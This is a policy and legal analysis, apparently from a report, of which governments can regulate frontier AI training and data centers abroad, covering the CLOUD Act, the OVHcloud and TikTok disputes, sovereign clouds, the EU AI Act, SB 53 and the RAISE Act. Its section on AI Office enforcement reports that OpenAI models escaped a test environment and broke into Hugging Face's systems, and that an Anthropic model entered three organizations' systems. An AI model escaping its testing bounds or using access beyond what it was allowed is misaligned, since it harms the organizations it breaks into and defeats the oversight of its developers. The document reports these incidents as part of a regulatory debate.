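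Courts cannot correct this quickly. On November 24, 2026, the Department of Justice announced that a jury had convicted Huawei and three subsidiaries of violating sanctions on Iran, lying to banks and other crimes (*Chinese Tech Giant Huawei and Subsidiaries Convicted of Sanctions Violations*, 2026). Prosecutors had accused Huawei of telling banks that Skycom, which did business in Iran, was merely a partner when Huawei in fact controlled it. The verdict shows that a court can look through a corporate structure and punish the parent, even one based in China. But it came almost eight years after the first charges became public, while a training run like the one in Johor takes a month.

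## Disputes over data centers run by foreign companies

The disputes below are about whose orders a data center's operator has to obey. Everyone knows who runs the data center and where it is, whereas in the chip cases governments struggled to find out who was using the hardware. Most of the disputes concern stored data, such as emails and customer records, because that is what police and intelligence services have mainly wanted from foreign data centers so far.

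### Microsoft's emails in Dublin

In December 2013 a federal magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for the contents of a Microsoft email account in a drug investigation. Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the United States, but the messages were in its data center in Dublin. It had stored them there based on the country the customer gave when signing up, which it did not verify. Microsoft refused to hand over the messages, arguing that an American warrant has no force in Ireland.

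The government replied that no American official would have to go to Ireland, because a Microsoft employee in the United States could copy the messages with a few commands. It compared this to a subpoena, whose recipient has to fetch its own documents from wherever it keeps them. Two judges accepted this argument.

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, reversed the earlier rulings in 2016. The statute behind the warrant dated from 1986 and did not mention data abroad, so the court presumed that it applied only within the United States. The court then had to decide where the relevant conduct would occur. It held that the statute was mainly about protecting privacy, and that the invasion of privacy would occur in Dublin, where the messages were stored. For the next two years, whether such a warrant could reach data in a case in that circuit depended on where the server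 was.

This rule was awkward even for judges who had voted for it. Judge Gerard Lynch, who agreed with the result, pointed out that the result would be the same if the customer were an American who had lied about living abroad. In 2017 a magistrate judge in Pennsylvania declined to follow the decision in a case about Google. Google's network moved files between countries automatically and sometimes split one file among several places, so investigators could not easily tell which foreign government to ask for the data.

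The Supreme Court heard the Microsoft case in February 2018, but Congress settled the issue in March by passing the CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act). The government obtained a new warrant under the act, and the Court dismissed the case as moot.

### Possession, custody or control

Under the CLOUD Act, a provider of communications or remote computing services must disclose data covered by a valid order if the data is in its "possession, custody, or control", whether inside or outside the United States. American courts have long used this phrase for documents in lawsuits. Possession and custody are fairly plain, but control is broader. Some courts ask whether the company has a legal right to obtain the data, and others ask whether it can obtain the data in practice. A parent company normally has both the right and the ability to obtain data from a subsidiary it owns outright,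 so the Texas operator in the invented training run would find it hard to deny control over customer records in Johor.

The law is close to a headquarters rule, but it applies to any provider under the jurisdiction of US courts. An American headquarters is enough to bring a company under the law, but a foreign company can also be covered if it does enough business in the United States.

Under the act, a provider has 14 days to ask the court to cancel or change the order if it reasonably believes that the customer is a foreigner living abroad and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government". The court can agree only if disclosure would actually break that law and the interests of justice favor the objection. The court weighs factors such as the penalties the provider faces, its ties to the United States, and whether investigators could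 get the data in time by another route.

A foreign government counts as "qualifying" only if it has a data-access agreement with the United States and gives providers similar rights to object. Britain and Australia were the first to conclude such agreements. A provider that objects on the basis of a non-qualifying country's law has to rely on comity, the older practice by which judges give some weight to foreign states' interests. The act leaves comity in place but does not guarantee any particular result.

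Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, testified under oath in May 2026 that the CLOUD Act does not permit bulk or automatic access, and that an order for the content of messages requires a judge and probable cause of a serious crime (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). This is a fair description of criminal warrants, but it leaves out intelligence gathering, for which the United States has other powers. A French Senate document lists the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act alongside the CLOUD Act among the laws that it says let US authorities compel a provider to disclose customers' data wherever it is stored. Under one part of that surveillance act, a court approves the general procedures for targeting foreigners abroad, not each target.

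De Bilbao also pointed out that the European Union has a law similar to the CLOUD Act. Its e-evidence regulation, adopted in 2023 and applicable since August 2026, lets an authority in one member state order a cloud provider directly to produce evidence, wherever the data is. Jurisdiction depends on whether the provider offers services in the EU. Europeans who object to the CLOUD Act therefore can't easily argue that a server's location should determine who has access to its data.

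### Canada's order to OVHcloud

OVHcloud, a French cloud provider, has the strongest reason of any European company to argue this anyway. On April 19, 2024, in a national security investigation, the Canadian police obtained an order for customer information linked to four internet addresses on servers in France, Britain and Australia. The order named both the French parent and its Canadian subsidiary, and covered account data and metadata but not the content of communications.

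OVHcloud objected that the subsidiary had no access to the records and that the parent did not operate in Canada. French law also forbids companies to hand over such data outside official treaty channels, with penalties of up to €90,000 and six months in prison, according to Techzine's *Canadian court may threaten European sovereignty*. France offered to speed up a request under its legal assistance treaty with Canada.

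In September 2025 the Ontario Court of Justice rejected these arguments. The fullest account is privacylawyer.ca's *What digital sovereignty?* (2025), a Canadian lawyer's blog post that strongly disagrees with the ruling. The judge found that the subsidiary had enough "possession or control", partly because it had once supplied the police with information about an address in Germany. The judge also held that the order bound the parent directly, because OVHcloud ran data centers in Canada and presented itself online as one worldwide business, which gave the parent a "virtual presence" there. The French law applied, but the judge gave it little weight because France rarely enforced it. The treaty was an alternative that the police did not have to use.

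The blog's most convincing criticism is that a subsidiary does not control its parent. A Quebec court had recently ordered a Canadian bank to produce a foreign subsidiary's records, but the bank was the parent in that case. When a subsidiary passes on a request and its parent helps, this shows only that the parent was willing. If courts treat such help as proof of control, subsidiaries have a reason to stop cooperating. The blog also objects to "virtual presence", which it traces to a 2018 case in which Craigslist, an American website, had promised to comply with any Canadian order, a promise OVHcloud had not made.

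OVHcloud (2026) confirmed on July 31 that Canada had criminally charged both companies with failing to comply with the order and with obstruction of justice. The companies deny the charges and say they will contest them "fully and vigorously". Canada has won the argument over jurisdiction in one court, but neither that ruling nor the charges guarantee that it will get the data.

Canada based its claim on OVHcloud's business and subsidiary there, although the company's headquarters and the servers were in other countries. Its leverage presumably comes from the company's assets in Canada, including two data centers. If other courts follow this reasoning, host states could have power beyond their territory. Malaysia, for example, could demand records that a Texas company holds in Texas because the company has a subsidiary in Johor.

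### What Microsoft told the French Senate

France has faced the other side of the same problem with Microsoft. On June 10, 2025, a Senate inquiry into public purchasing questioned two of the company's French executives under oath. The Sénat's *Convocation* (2025) lists them as Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs, and Pierre Lagarde, technical director for the public sector. According to Heise's *Not sovereign*, the discussion concerned data that Microsoft receives through UGAP, a central buyer for schools, town halls and other public bodies.

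The senators asked Carniaux to guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to foreign authorities without the French authorities' agreement. Carniaux answered, "No, I can't guarantee that", in the translation that Pixel Envy's *French Data Under U.S. Firms Is Not Protected From U.S. Government Access* reproduces. ActuIA quotes another line from the hearing: "If we are compelled, we provide the data". According to PPC Land, Lagarde testified that European customers' data stays in the EU.

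These statements are compatible, because storing data in France brings it under French law without removing it from Microsoft's control. Carniaux did not testify that Microsoft had handed over any such data, and de Bilbao swore in 2026 that the company had never disclosed a French public-sector customer's data to a foreign authority. The testimony is good evidence of what Microsoft believes it would have to do, but not that the United States has made it do so.

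The senators thought the risk was reason enough not to use Microsoft for sensitive data. The Sénat's summary of the inquiry, *L'urgence d'agir pour éviter la sortie de route*, called it a serious error to host France's national health data platform with Microsoft. The ministry had defended Microsoft as the only provider that met all the requirements. Documents the inquiry obtained suggested that a French alternative was secure enough but would have cost more and taken five to eight months longer. Microsoft was supposed to host the platform for two years, but six years after the launch the government had still not moved it.

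### How sovereign clouds work

Cloud companies have responded by selling "sovereign" services, which promise customers more protection from foreign governments. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) reviewed the main ones in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* and found that they often change the form of dependence on American companies without ending it. The services combine a few basic measures that do very different things.

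Some arrangements leave the American company in charge and add technical controls. In Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud, customers can keep their encryption keys outside Microsoft's systems and withdraw access at any time. If a court then orders Microsoft to hand over the files, the order is still valid, but Microsoft can produce only scrambled text. This protection works best for stored files, because ordinary software has to decrypt data before processing it, though special chip features can protect data during processing too. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to challenge in court any order to suspend their European services. Meinhardt and colleagues see such promises as an implicit admission that the controls do not remove American jurisdiction.

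A company can also hire local staff through a local subsidiary. Amazon has gone furthest with this, setting up a European cloud isolated from its global network. Local managers may refuse an order from headquarters because it would break European law, and headquarters may struggle to get around them. But if Amazon owns the subsidiary, it can normally replace the subsidiary's directors, and an American court can order Amazon to use that power.

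A separate local owner changes the legal position. The French companies Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, a cloud based on Microsoft's technology. De Bilbao testified that Microsoft has no shares in Bleu and no operational control over it, and that Bleu's services are physically disconnected from Microsoft's public cloud. The French defense company Thales controls S3NS, which uses Google's technology. Google has only an observer's seat, with no vote or veto. If these descriptions are accurate, an American order requiring Microsoft or Google to hand over data from Bleu's or S3NS's customers would fail the control test, because neither company could obtain the data.

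Both clouds aim for SecNumCloud, a French government security qualification, which S3NS obtained in December 2025. Under the qualification's rules, a single shareholder from outside the EU can hold at most 24 percent of a provider, and all such shareholders together at most 39 percent. Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes, a public affairs director at Google Cloud, told the Assemblée nationale that Google itself could not qualify because its nationality and capital are American.

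The last measure is to run the system without any connection to the company that designed it. Google sells such isolated systems, which include AI, mostly to defense and financial customers. Cutting the connection prevents the American company from remotely copying data or switching anything off. Disconnection alone does not change who has legal authority over the equipment, but a customer that runs the system in its own building may also have sole control of the data.

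| Measure | Legal reach of a US order | Practical reach over stored data | Practical reach over a training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company stores data locally | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Customer holds the keys | Unchanged | Company can supply only unreadable files | Company can still shut off the chips |
| Local staff in an American-owned subsidiary | Mostly unchanged | Staff may refuse | Staff may refuse |
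| System disconnected from its American designer | Depends on who owns and runs it | No remote copying | No remote shutdown |
| Independent local owner and operator | No control over data through the American supplier | Depends on the operator | Depends on the operator |

Clouds in the final row still depend partly on the United States. Bleu and S3NS need software updates from their American suppliers, and any cloud that trains large models needs chips, which US export rules cover wherever they are. The same is true of the "AI factories" that Nvidia helps national telecommunications companies build. Meinhardt and colleagues counted 25 countries with such projects by June 2026. Nvidia markets them as beyond the reach of foreign authorities because a domestic company runs them on domestic soil. That may be true of orders for data, but a domestic operator doesn't help a country that the United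 States refuses to supply.

### The EU's four levels of sovereignty

On June 3, 2026, the European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which would turn some of these distinctions into law. Much of the act is about building data centers faster. It aims to triple the EU's capacity within five to seven years, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). The contested part is a system of four assurance levels for public purchases of cloud and AI services. According to Hogan Lovells, this system draws on SecNumCloud.

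Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* summarizes what each level demands.

| Level | Main requirement | Closest anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure located in the EU | Location |
| 2 | Demonstrated independence from non-EU countries | Location, with limits on foreign influence |
| 3 | EU ownership and control, and criteria for staff | Headquarters |
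| 4 | Transparency and control over the whole supply chain, with no interference by non-EU countries | Headquarters, extended to suppliers |

The Commission's ranking places data center location alone at Level 1 of four, according to *Europe Has Drafted Four Levels of "Sovereign"*, a blog post by the hosting company AVSISP. Huynh (2026), in *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?*, argues that the stricter levels would protect sensitive work from laws that apply to a provider wherever it operates, such as the US CLOUD Act and China's National Intelligence Law, which obliges Chinese companies to help the state's intelligence services even abroad. The stricter levels also mean higher costs and, for now, less capable services.

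Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* reports that member states would assess the risks of their own public services and choose a level accordingly. A private developer could still train a model on an American-run cloud in France, because the levels apply only to what public bodies buy. The three largest American providers have about 70 percent of the European cloud market, so a general ban on American providers would be very disruptive.

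The proposal is not in force, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments both have to approve it. AVSISP gives late 2027 as the target for adoption, after which member states would have a year to decide what level their services need. Mondaq notes that the abrupt suspension of a leading American AI model, nine days after the announcement, drew unexpected attention to the plan.

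European ownership also offers less protection than the levels may suggest. In April 2026, OVHcloud (2026) announced that EU institutions had selected its consortium to provide a sovereign cloud. Three months later, OVHcloud was facing criminal charges in Canada over data on servers outside the country. A company headquartered in Europe can still face pressure in any country where it has a subsidiary and something to lose.

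The EU seems aware of this in its dealings with Canada. In *What If the U.S. Demanded This?*, Geist (2026) presents the EU's conditions for Canadian cloud companies as if Washington had imposed them, to show how demanding they are. Under the EU's actual conditions, Canadian companies could compete for sensitive EU contracts only if their data centers, data and staff were in the EU and the staff were EU citizens. Canada's police and security agencies would also have to give up any powers over cloud providers that conflict with EU rules on government access to data. The order to OVHcloud looks like a use of such a power.

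### TikTok's data in Texas

The United States reached the same conclusion about location in the case of TikTok, whose owner, ByteDance, is based in Beijing. To satisfy American officials, TikTok moved its US user data to servers run by Oracle, an American company then headquartered in Texas, and put the data under a special US subsidiary. It called the plan Project Texas. In 2022 it offered the government an agreement that would have let Oracle inspect the app's source code and let the government shut down the service in the United States if TikTok broke certain terms.

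On paper, this proposal gave the United States almost everything a host state could want, including local servers, a local operator and a way to stop the service. But officials rejected it because they did not trust ByteDance to comply and doubted they could detect violations. The government told the court that the source code had about two billion lines and that Oracle would need three years to review it. Some data would also have kept going to ByteDance, and engineers in China would still have worked on the recommendation algorithm.

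Congress passed a law in April 2024 that required ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's US business. Otherwise, app stores and hosting companies would have to stop supporting the app in the United States or face fines of up to $5,000 per user. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025, mainly because of the risk that China could obtain Americans' data. President Trump delayed enforcement several times before a new joint venture took over in January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake, and the Emirati fund MGX each own 15 percent. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just below the law's 20 percent limit.

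The United States, as the host state, won the TikTok dispute by using access to its market. American officials could threaten the companies that distributed TikTok, which were within their reach, and did not need to enforce an order in Beijing. China also influenced the outcome, because its export controls cover recommendation algorithms and ByteDance needed permission to transfer one. TikTok had about 170 million American users to lose, while a developer that only rents chips in a country and sells nothing there has much less to lose by leaving.

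Two billion lines of constantly changing code are also hard to inspect. A country may be unable to tell what the machines on its territory are doing, even if an experienced company is willing to examine them.

### Sharing or giving up authority over a site

Malaysia's approach differs from both the European and the American ones. According to Huynh, it has welcomed data centers from both Amazon and Alibaba so that neither the United States nor China can easily pressure it by cutting off access. In return, it accepts that both American and Chinese law may apply to computers on its soil. Other governments have tried to settle such overlaps in advance by agreement.

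Data embassies are the most complete example of a host state giving up authority over a data center on its territory. A&O Shearman's *Geopolitics, AI, and data center development* describes them as cloud facilities under another country's legal jurisdiction, and names Luxembourg and Saudi Arabia as hosts. Estonia, which suffered a wave of cyberattacks in 2007, signed the first agreement with Luxembourg in 2017 so that it could keep copies of vital government records abroad. The premises are inviolable, much like an embassy's, so Luxembourg's officials need Estonia's permission to enter. Luxembourg has therefore given up its power to search the site, which normally makes location a strong basis for regulation.

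This works for Estonia because the data belongs to a government and is not meant to earn money. Saudi Arabia has proposed extending the idea to commercial computing. In April 2025, its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for comment, which would allow three kinds of hub. A private hub would be for a foreign government's own use, much like Estonia's site in Luxembourg. In an extended hub, a company would run the facility for customers under the foreign country's law, by agreement with both governments. A virtual hub would let a Saudi-based provider store customers' content under the law of a foreign state approved by the Saudi government, and Saudi authorities would help carry out that state's court orders.

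With an extended hub, frontier training could fall under the same country's law whether headquarters or location decides who regulates it. If a San Francisco developer trained a model in an American hub near Riyadh, US law would apply to both the developer and the data center, and American inspectors might be able to enter the building under the agreement. But the draft is mainly about data, and it does not require the foreign state to have any law on training. A developer could look for a hub under the law of a country that has none, in which case Saudi Arabia would have given up its authority over training to a government that does not regulate it.

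The arrangements in the United Arab Emirates work through licenses and contracts and do not change formal sovereignty. In May 2025 the US and UAE governments announced a data center campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. The Emirati technology company G42 is building it. The US Commerce Department said that American companies would operate the data centers and that the UAE would bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, including protections against chip diversion. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the first gigawatt, known as Stargate UAE.

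Microsoft's earlier partnership with G42 has a similar basis. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, the two companies signed a binding assurance agreement, drawn up in consultation with both governments, that covers security, export controls and checks on customers. In November 2025 the Commerce Department also approved sales to G42 itself of chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, on condition that G42 met security and reporting requirements.

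These terms may be the most promising model for supervising a training run abroad. The host state has consented, American operators hold the records, and Washington can refuse further chips if anyone breaks the rules. But the published descriptions focus on keeping chips and data away from China and do not mention checking how a developer trains its models. The UAE agreed because it wanted hundreds of thousands of American chips, and the United States cannot offer every host state that many.

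### From stored data to a training run

The rulings on stored data apply most directly to the records of a training run, such as the developer's plans, the cloud contract and the logs of chip use, because a company can copy and send them. Under a control test, the US government could demand these records from the Texas operator even if the only copies were in Johor, but it would need a suitable legal power. CLOUD Act orders serve criminal investigations, so if no law makes dangerous training a crime, the government may have no grounds for a warrant. A regulator would need its own authority to request information.

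It would also need to be much faster. From the Canadian order to OVHcloud's announcement of the charges took 833 days, enough for 28 consecutive training runs like the one in Johor. The Microsoft dispute took more than four years. Even the treaty route, which France promised to complete in weeks, could take most of a 29-day run. Companies obey most orders without contesting them, so these cases are unusually slow, but a company with a frontier model at stake might well contest an order.

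The rulings do not help with physical inspection, which still needs the host state's permission. An order can require the parent company to provide an inventory of the chips, but someone has to count them at the data center to verify it.

Two incidents from 2025 are closer to stopping a training run than any of the data cases. Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, lost access to a Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied suspending services to the court itself but acknowledged that the court's "sanctioned official" had been disconnected. In July, Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the service within days.

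In both incidents a customer's service was cut off remotely, and the Nayara case suggests how a host state might reverse such a shutdown. India had a court that could hear the customer's complaint and a market that Microsoft did not want to lose. Copying a customer's email doesn't interrupt its service, but a customer whose 100,000 chips stop working notices at once and can ask the host government for help. If that government wants the training run to continue, a lot depends on whether local staff can restart the machines without headquarters, as a sovereign cloud with an independent local operator is designed to allow.

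In one respect, location is a better basis for jurisdiction over training than it was over email. Google's files could cross borders in an instant, but 100,000 chips stay in the same building for the whole month, and the Malaysian police can cut the power. The unfinished model, however, is as easy to move as any email. Developers regularly save checkpoints, copies of the model from which training can resume. If the police cut the power on the tenth day and the latest checkpoint is already on a server in another country, the engineers can continue there as soon as they find enough chips. Malaysia's order wouldn't apply there, but an American order to the developer still would.

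## Laws and lawsuits that turn on where a model is offered or was trained

A market rule is attractive because a developer that can move its checkpoints out of Malaysia in an afternoon still can't move its customers. The developer in the Johor example comes under French and EU law as soon as it sells subscriptions in France. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, contains the most detailed rule of this kind.

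### Who the EU AI Act covers

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers providers that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 2*, text as amended in 2026). A provider is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, even for free. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list network access, downloadable weights and a chatbot on a website among the examples of "placing on the market". A French company that trained a model in Paris and sold it only in Japan would have no duties under the act as the provider of that model.

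A foreign provider must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it offers the model there. Under Article 54, the representative keeps the model's technical documentation for ten years and answers requests from the AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces these rules. It has to resign if the provider breaks the act. This gives the AI Office a contact in the EU, although the representative need not own assets worth seizing.

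The act sets stricter requirements for models trained with more computation. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10^25 FLOP, the act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and its provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Johor run would pass the first threshold after about 42 minutes and the second on its third day.

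The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Since companies reserve chips well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before they start. One of its methods multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed the run achieves. For the Johor run:

100,000 × 2.5 million seconds × 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 0.4 ≈ 10^26 FLOP

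The provider must state the total training compute in its notification and explain how it estimated that figure. The Commission could therefore learn, months before the run, how many chips the provider plans to use and for how long. But the Commission's list of what to include does not mention the data center's location or operator.

### When the duties start

The text of the act supports two readings here. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its provider places it on the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exception. Yet in its guidelines, the Commission starts a model's "lifecycle" at the beginning of the large pre-training run, the main run that gives a model its general abilities, and expects the provider to assess risks continuously from then on. The Commission repeated this position to Soares for *Europe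 Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026).

Suppose the developer trains a model in March and starts selling it in France in September. On a narrow reading, the developer has no duties in March, but by September it must have documented the training and assessed the finished model. On the Commission's reading, it should have notified the Commission before the run and managed the risks throughout, and the AI Office could penalize it in September for what it failed to do in March.

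The Commission has the better argument about notification. Article 52 mentions the moment when a provider learns that its model will reach the threshold, and a recital (an explanatory passage in the preamble) notes that companies can know this before training ends. That language would have little purpose if the duty began only at release. The narrow reading is stronger for the other duties, because another recital states that providers' obligations apply once their models are on the market. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

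Even under the Commission's reading, the duty depends on a later sale in the EU. If the developer abandons the model in June, the developer never becomes the provider of a model on the EU market, and a fine for the March run would be hard to defend. During training, the duty therefore serves mainly as a warning to companies that expect to sell in Europe.

### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can also use a model for a long time without selling it. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for about six months before releasing it in 2023. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if its internal use is "essential for providing a product or service" to others, or if that use affects people's rights in the EU. That test gives mixed results for an unreleased model from the Johor run.

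| Internal use of the model | Likely result under the Commission's test |
|---|---|
| Answers questions behind a service sold in France | On the market, if the service depends on it |
| Screens job applicants for the developer's Paris office | On the market, because it affects people's rights |
| Writes code for the developer's next model | Unclear |
| Runs experiments that lead to no product | Not on the market |

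The third use is probably the most important for frontier developers, which increasingly rely on AI to build AI. If the internal model wrote most of the code for a chatbot sold in France, a regulator could argue that the model is essential. The developer would reply that programmers have always used tools they do not sell, and the guidelines do not settle who would be right.

A developer might also keep its strongest model to itself and sell a smaller one distilled from it, meaning trained on its output. The Commission interprets "model" broadly in its guidelines, partly because distillation makes it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. It also counts later work by the same developer as part of the original model's lifecycle. On that basis the AI Office might trace the smaller model back to the Johor run, but the guidelines contain no such example.

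### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

The duties for these models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese news report (Gao, 2026), lists the new powers by article. The AI Office can demand documents and information (Article 91), obtain access to a model to evaluate it (Article 92), require corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). Corrective measures can include restricting a model in the EU, withdrawing it or recalling it. None of the four articles gives officials a right to enter a data center, even one in France.

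Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to €600 million. The powers apply wherever a company has its headquarters, and refusing a request for information can also lead to a fine (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

Before August, the regulators depended on companies' goodwill, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release in September, The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reported, but access to Anthropic's Mythos took five months from the original announcement. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 employees when the office's powers began, as Stan (2026)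 reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Agence Europe counted more than 30 recipients. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* says the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. Mätzler, whose law firm acts as a representative for AI companies, describes the supervision before the requests as very cooperative.

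The EU has had more trouble learning of incidents in time. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the act, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post. Soares also writes that, according to Brussels, OpenAI failed to file a required report on an earlier incident, in May.

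The AI Office then sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the Hugging Face break-in and a similar incident in which an Anthropic model entered three organizations' systems. According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) presents the investigation as the first test of whether the act applies to models that escape from testing.

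Lawyers dispute whether the act applies, because the companies were still testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes the Irish lawyer Barry Scannell, who considers it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as put into service. An unnamed Commission official conceded that the office would not enforce the act during testing, but argued that it applies once an escaped model affects the EU market. Article 2(8) keeps "testing in real world conditions" under the act, but the act defines this as planned testing of a system for its intended purpose, which an accidental break-in hardly fits.

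The Commission's theory is close to the effects principle because it starts from harm in Europe. It would not cover a dangerous training run in Johor that had not yet affected anyone outside the site. The investigation has so far produced requests, and neither Euronews nor Constantin reports a finding against either company.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and treats internal use more directly. It applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The strictest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million. The act defines an affiliate by control, so a small subsidiary of a rich parent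 can qualify as large. It defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

The definitions do not require a headquarters, data center or customer in California, so they apply to the Johor run if the developer plans to use more than 10^26 FLOP, including any later fine-tuning. Enforcement, however, depends on the developer's ties to the state. California can enforce the law against a San Francisco company because the company is based there, but for a Texas company it would have to point to sales or other business in California.

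Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the framework must cover the internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also explain how the developer secures unreleased weights, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. A bill analysis from the California Legislature adds that, every three months, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law lets a developer set another reasonable schedule.

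Under these requirements, California could learn about a powerful model that never goes on sale, which the EU might miss. But the reports are infrequent and contain only summaries. A 29-day training run could begin and end between two reports, and because they cover risks from using models internally, they may not mention the next run. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. SB 53 does not let the state order a developer to stop training, and the state neither writes nor approves the developer's published framework. The attorney general can sue a large developer that violates its own framework, for up to $1 million per violation.

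New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, has a more explicit territorial limit. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". A model would probably be covered if part of its training took place in a New York data center, if a team of engineers in Manhattan worked on it, or if a customer in Buffalo used it. This clause combines a location rule with a market rule, and a New York headquarters matters only if some of the development happens there.

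Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. The amendments replaced a test based on computing expenditure with one based on revenue, and dropped a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers will have 72 hours to report safety incidents, and the state will set up an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

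| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection required by the text | Offering the model in the EU | None stated | Development, deployment or operation partly in New York |
| Size of run for the main duties | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Revenue test for the main duties | None | $500 million | $500 million |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

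### Objections to state laws

Congress can override state laws by passing a federal statute. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked officials to draft legislation that would override many of them. The White House published its recommendations to Congress in March 2026. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so developers have to comply with SB 53 unless Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down.

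The order suggests the Constitution's commerce clause as one ground for lawsuits. The clause gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts have long inferred from it that states may not unduly burden that trade, even when Congress has not acted. In the leading recent case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although farmers outside the state raised nearly all the pork that Californians ate. The Court rejected the argument that a state law is almost automatically invalid if it controls conduct in other states.

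The ruling in *Ross* supports rules based on where a model is sold, since California may set conditions on what companies sell there even when those conditions change how they work in Iowa. It gives less support to a state that regulates training by a company that sells nothing there. The justices distinguished an earlier case, *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), in which Illinois had tried to regulate share purchases between people with no connection to the state. If California applied SB 53 to a Texas developer that trained in Texas and sold nothing in California, the law would look more like the one in *Edgar*. Most of this difficulty would disappear if the developer had its headquarters in San Francisco.

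Training a model abroad complicates the analysis because the Commerce Clause also covers trade with foreign nations. Courts scrutinize state laws that affect foreign trade more closely, since the country may need a single trade policy. A developer could argue that its contract for chips in Malaysia is for the federal government to regulate. That argument seems weak against a law that only requires a California company to publish plans and report risks in the state, but it would be stronger if California tried to ban the training run.

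### Companies with no local presence

Fines under a market rule matter only if the regulator can collect them or the company wants to keep selling in that market. Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photos from the internet to build a face recognition service for police. The EU's data protection law covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behavior there, so regulators could claim authority over Clearview even if it had no European customers.

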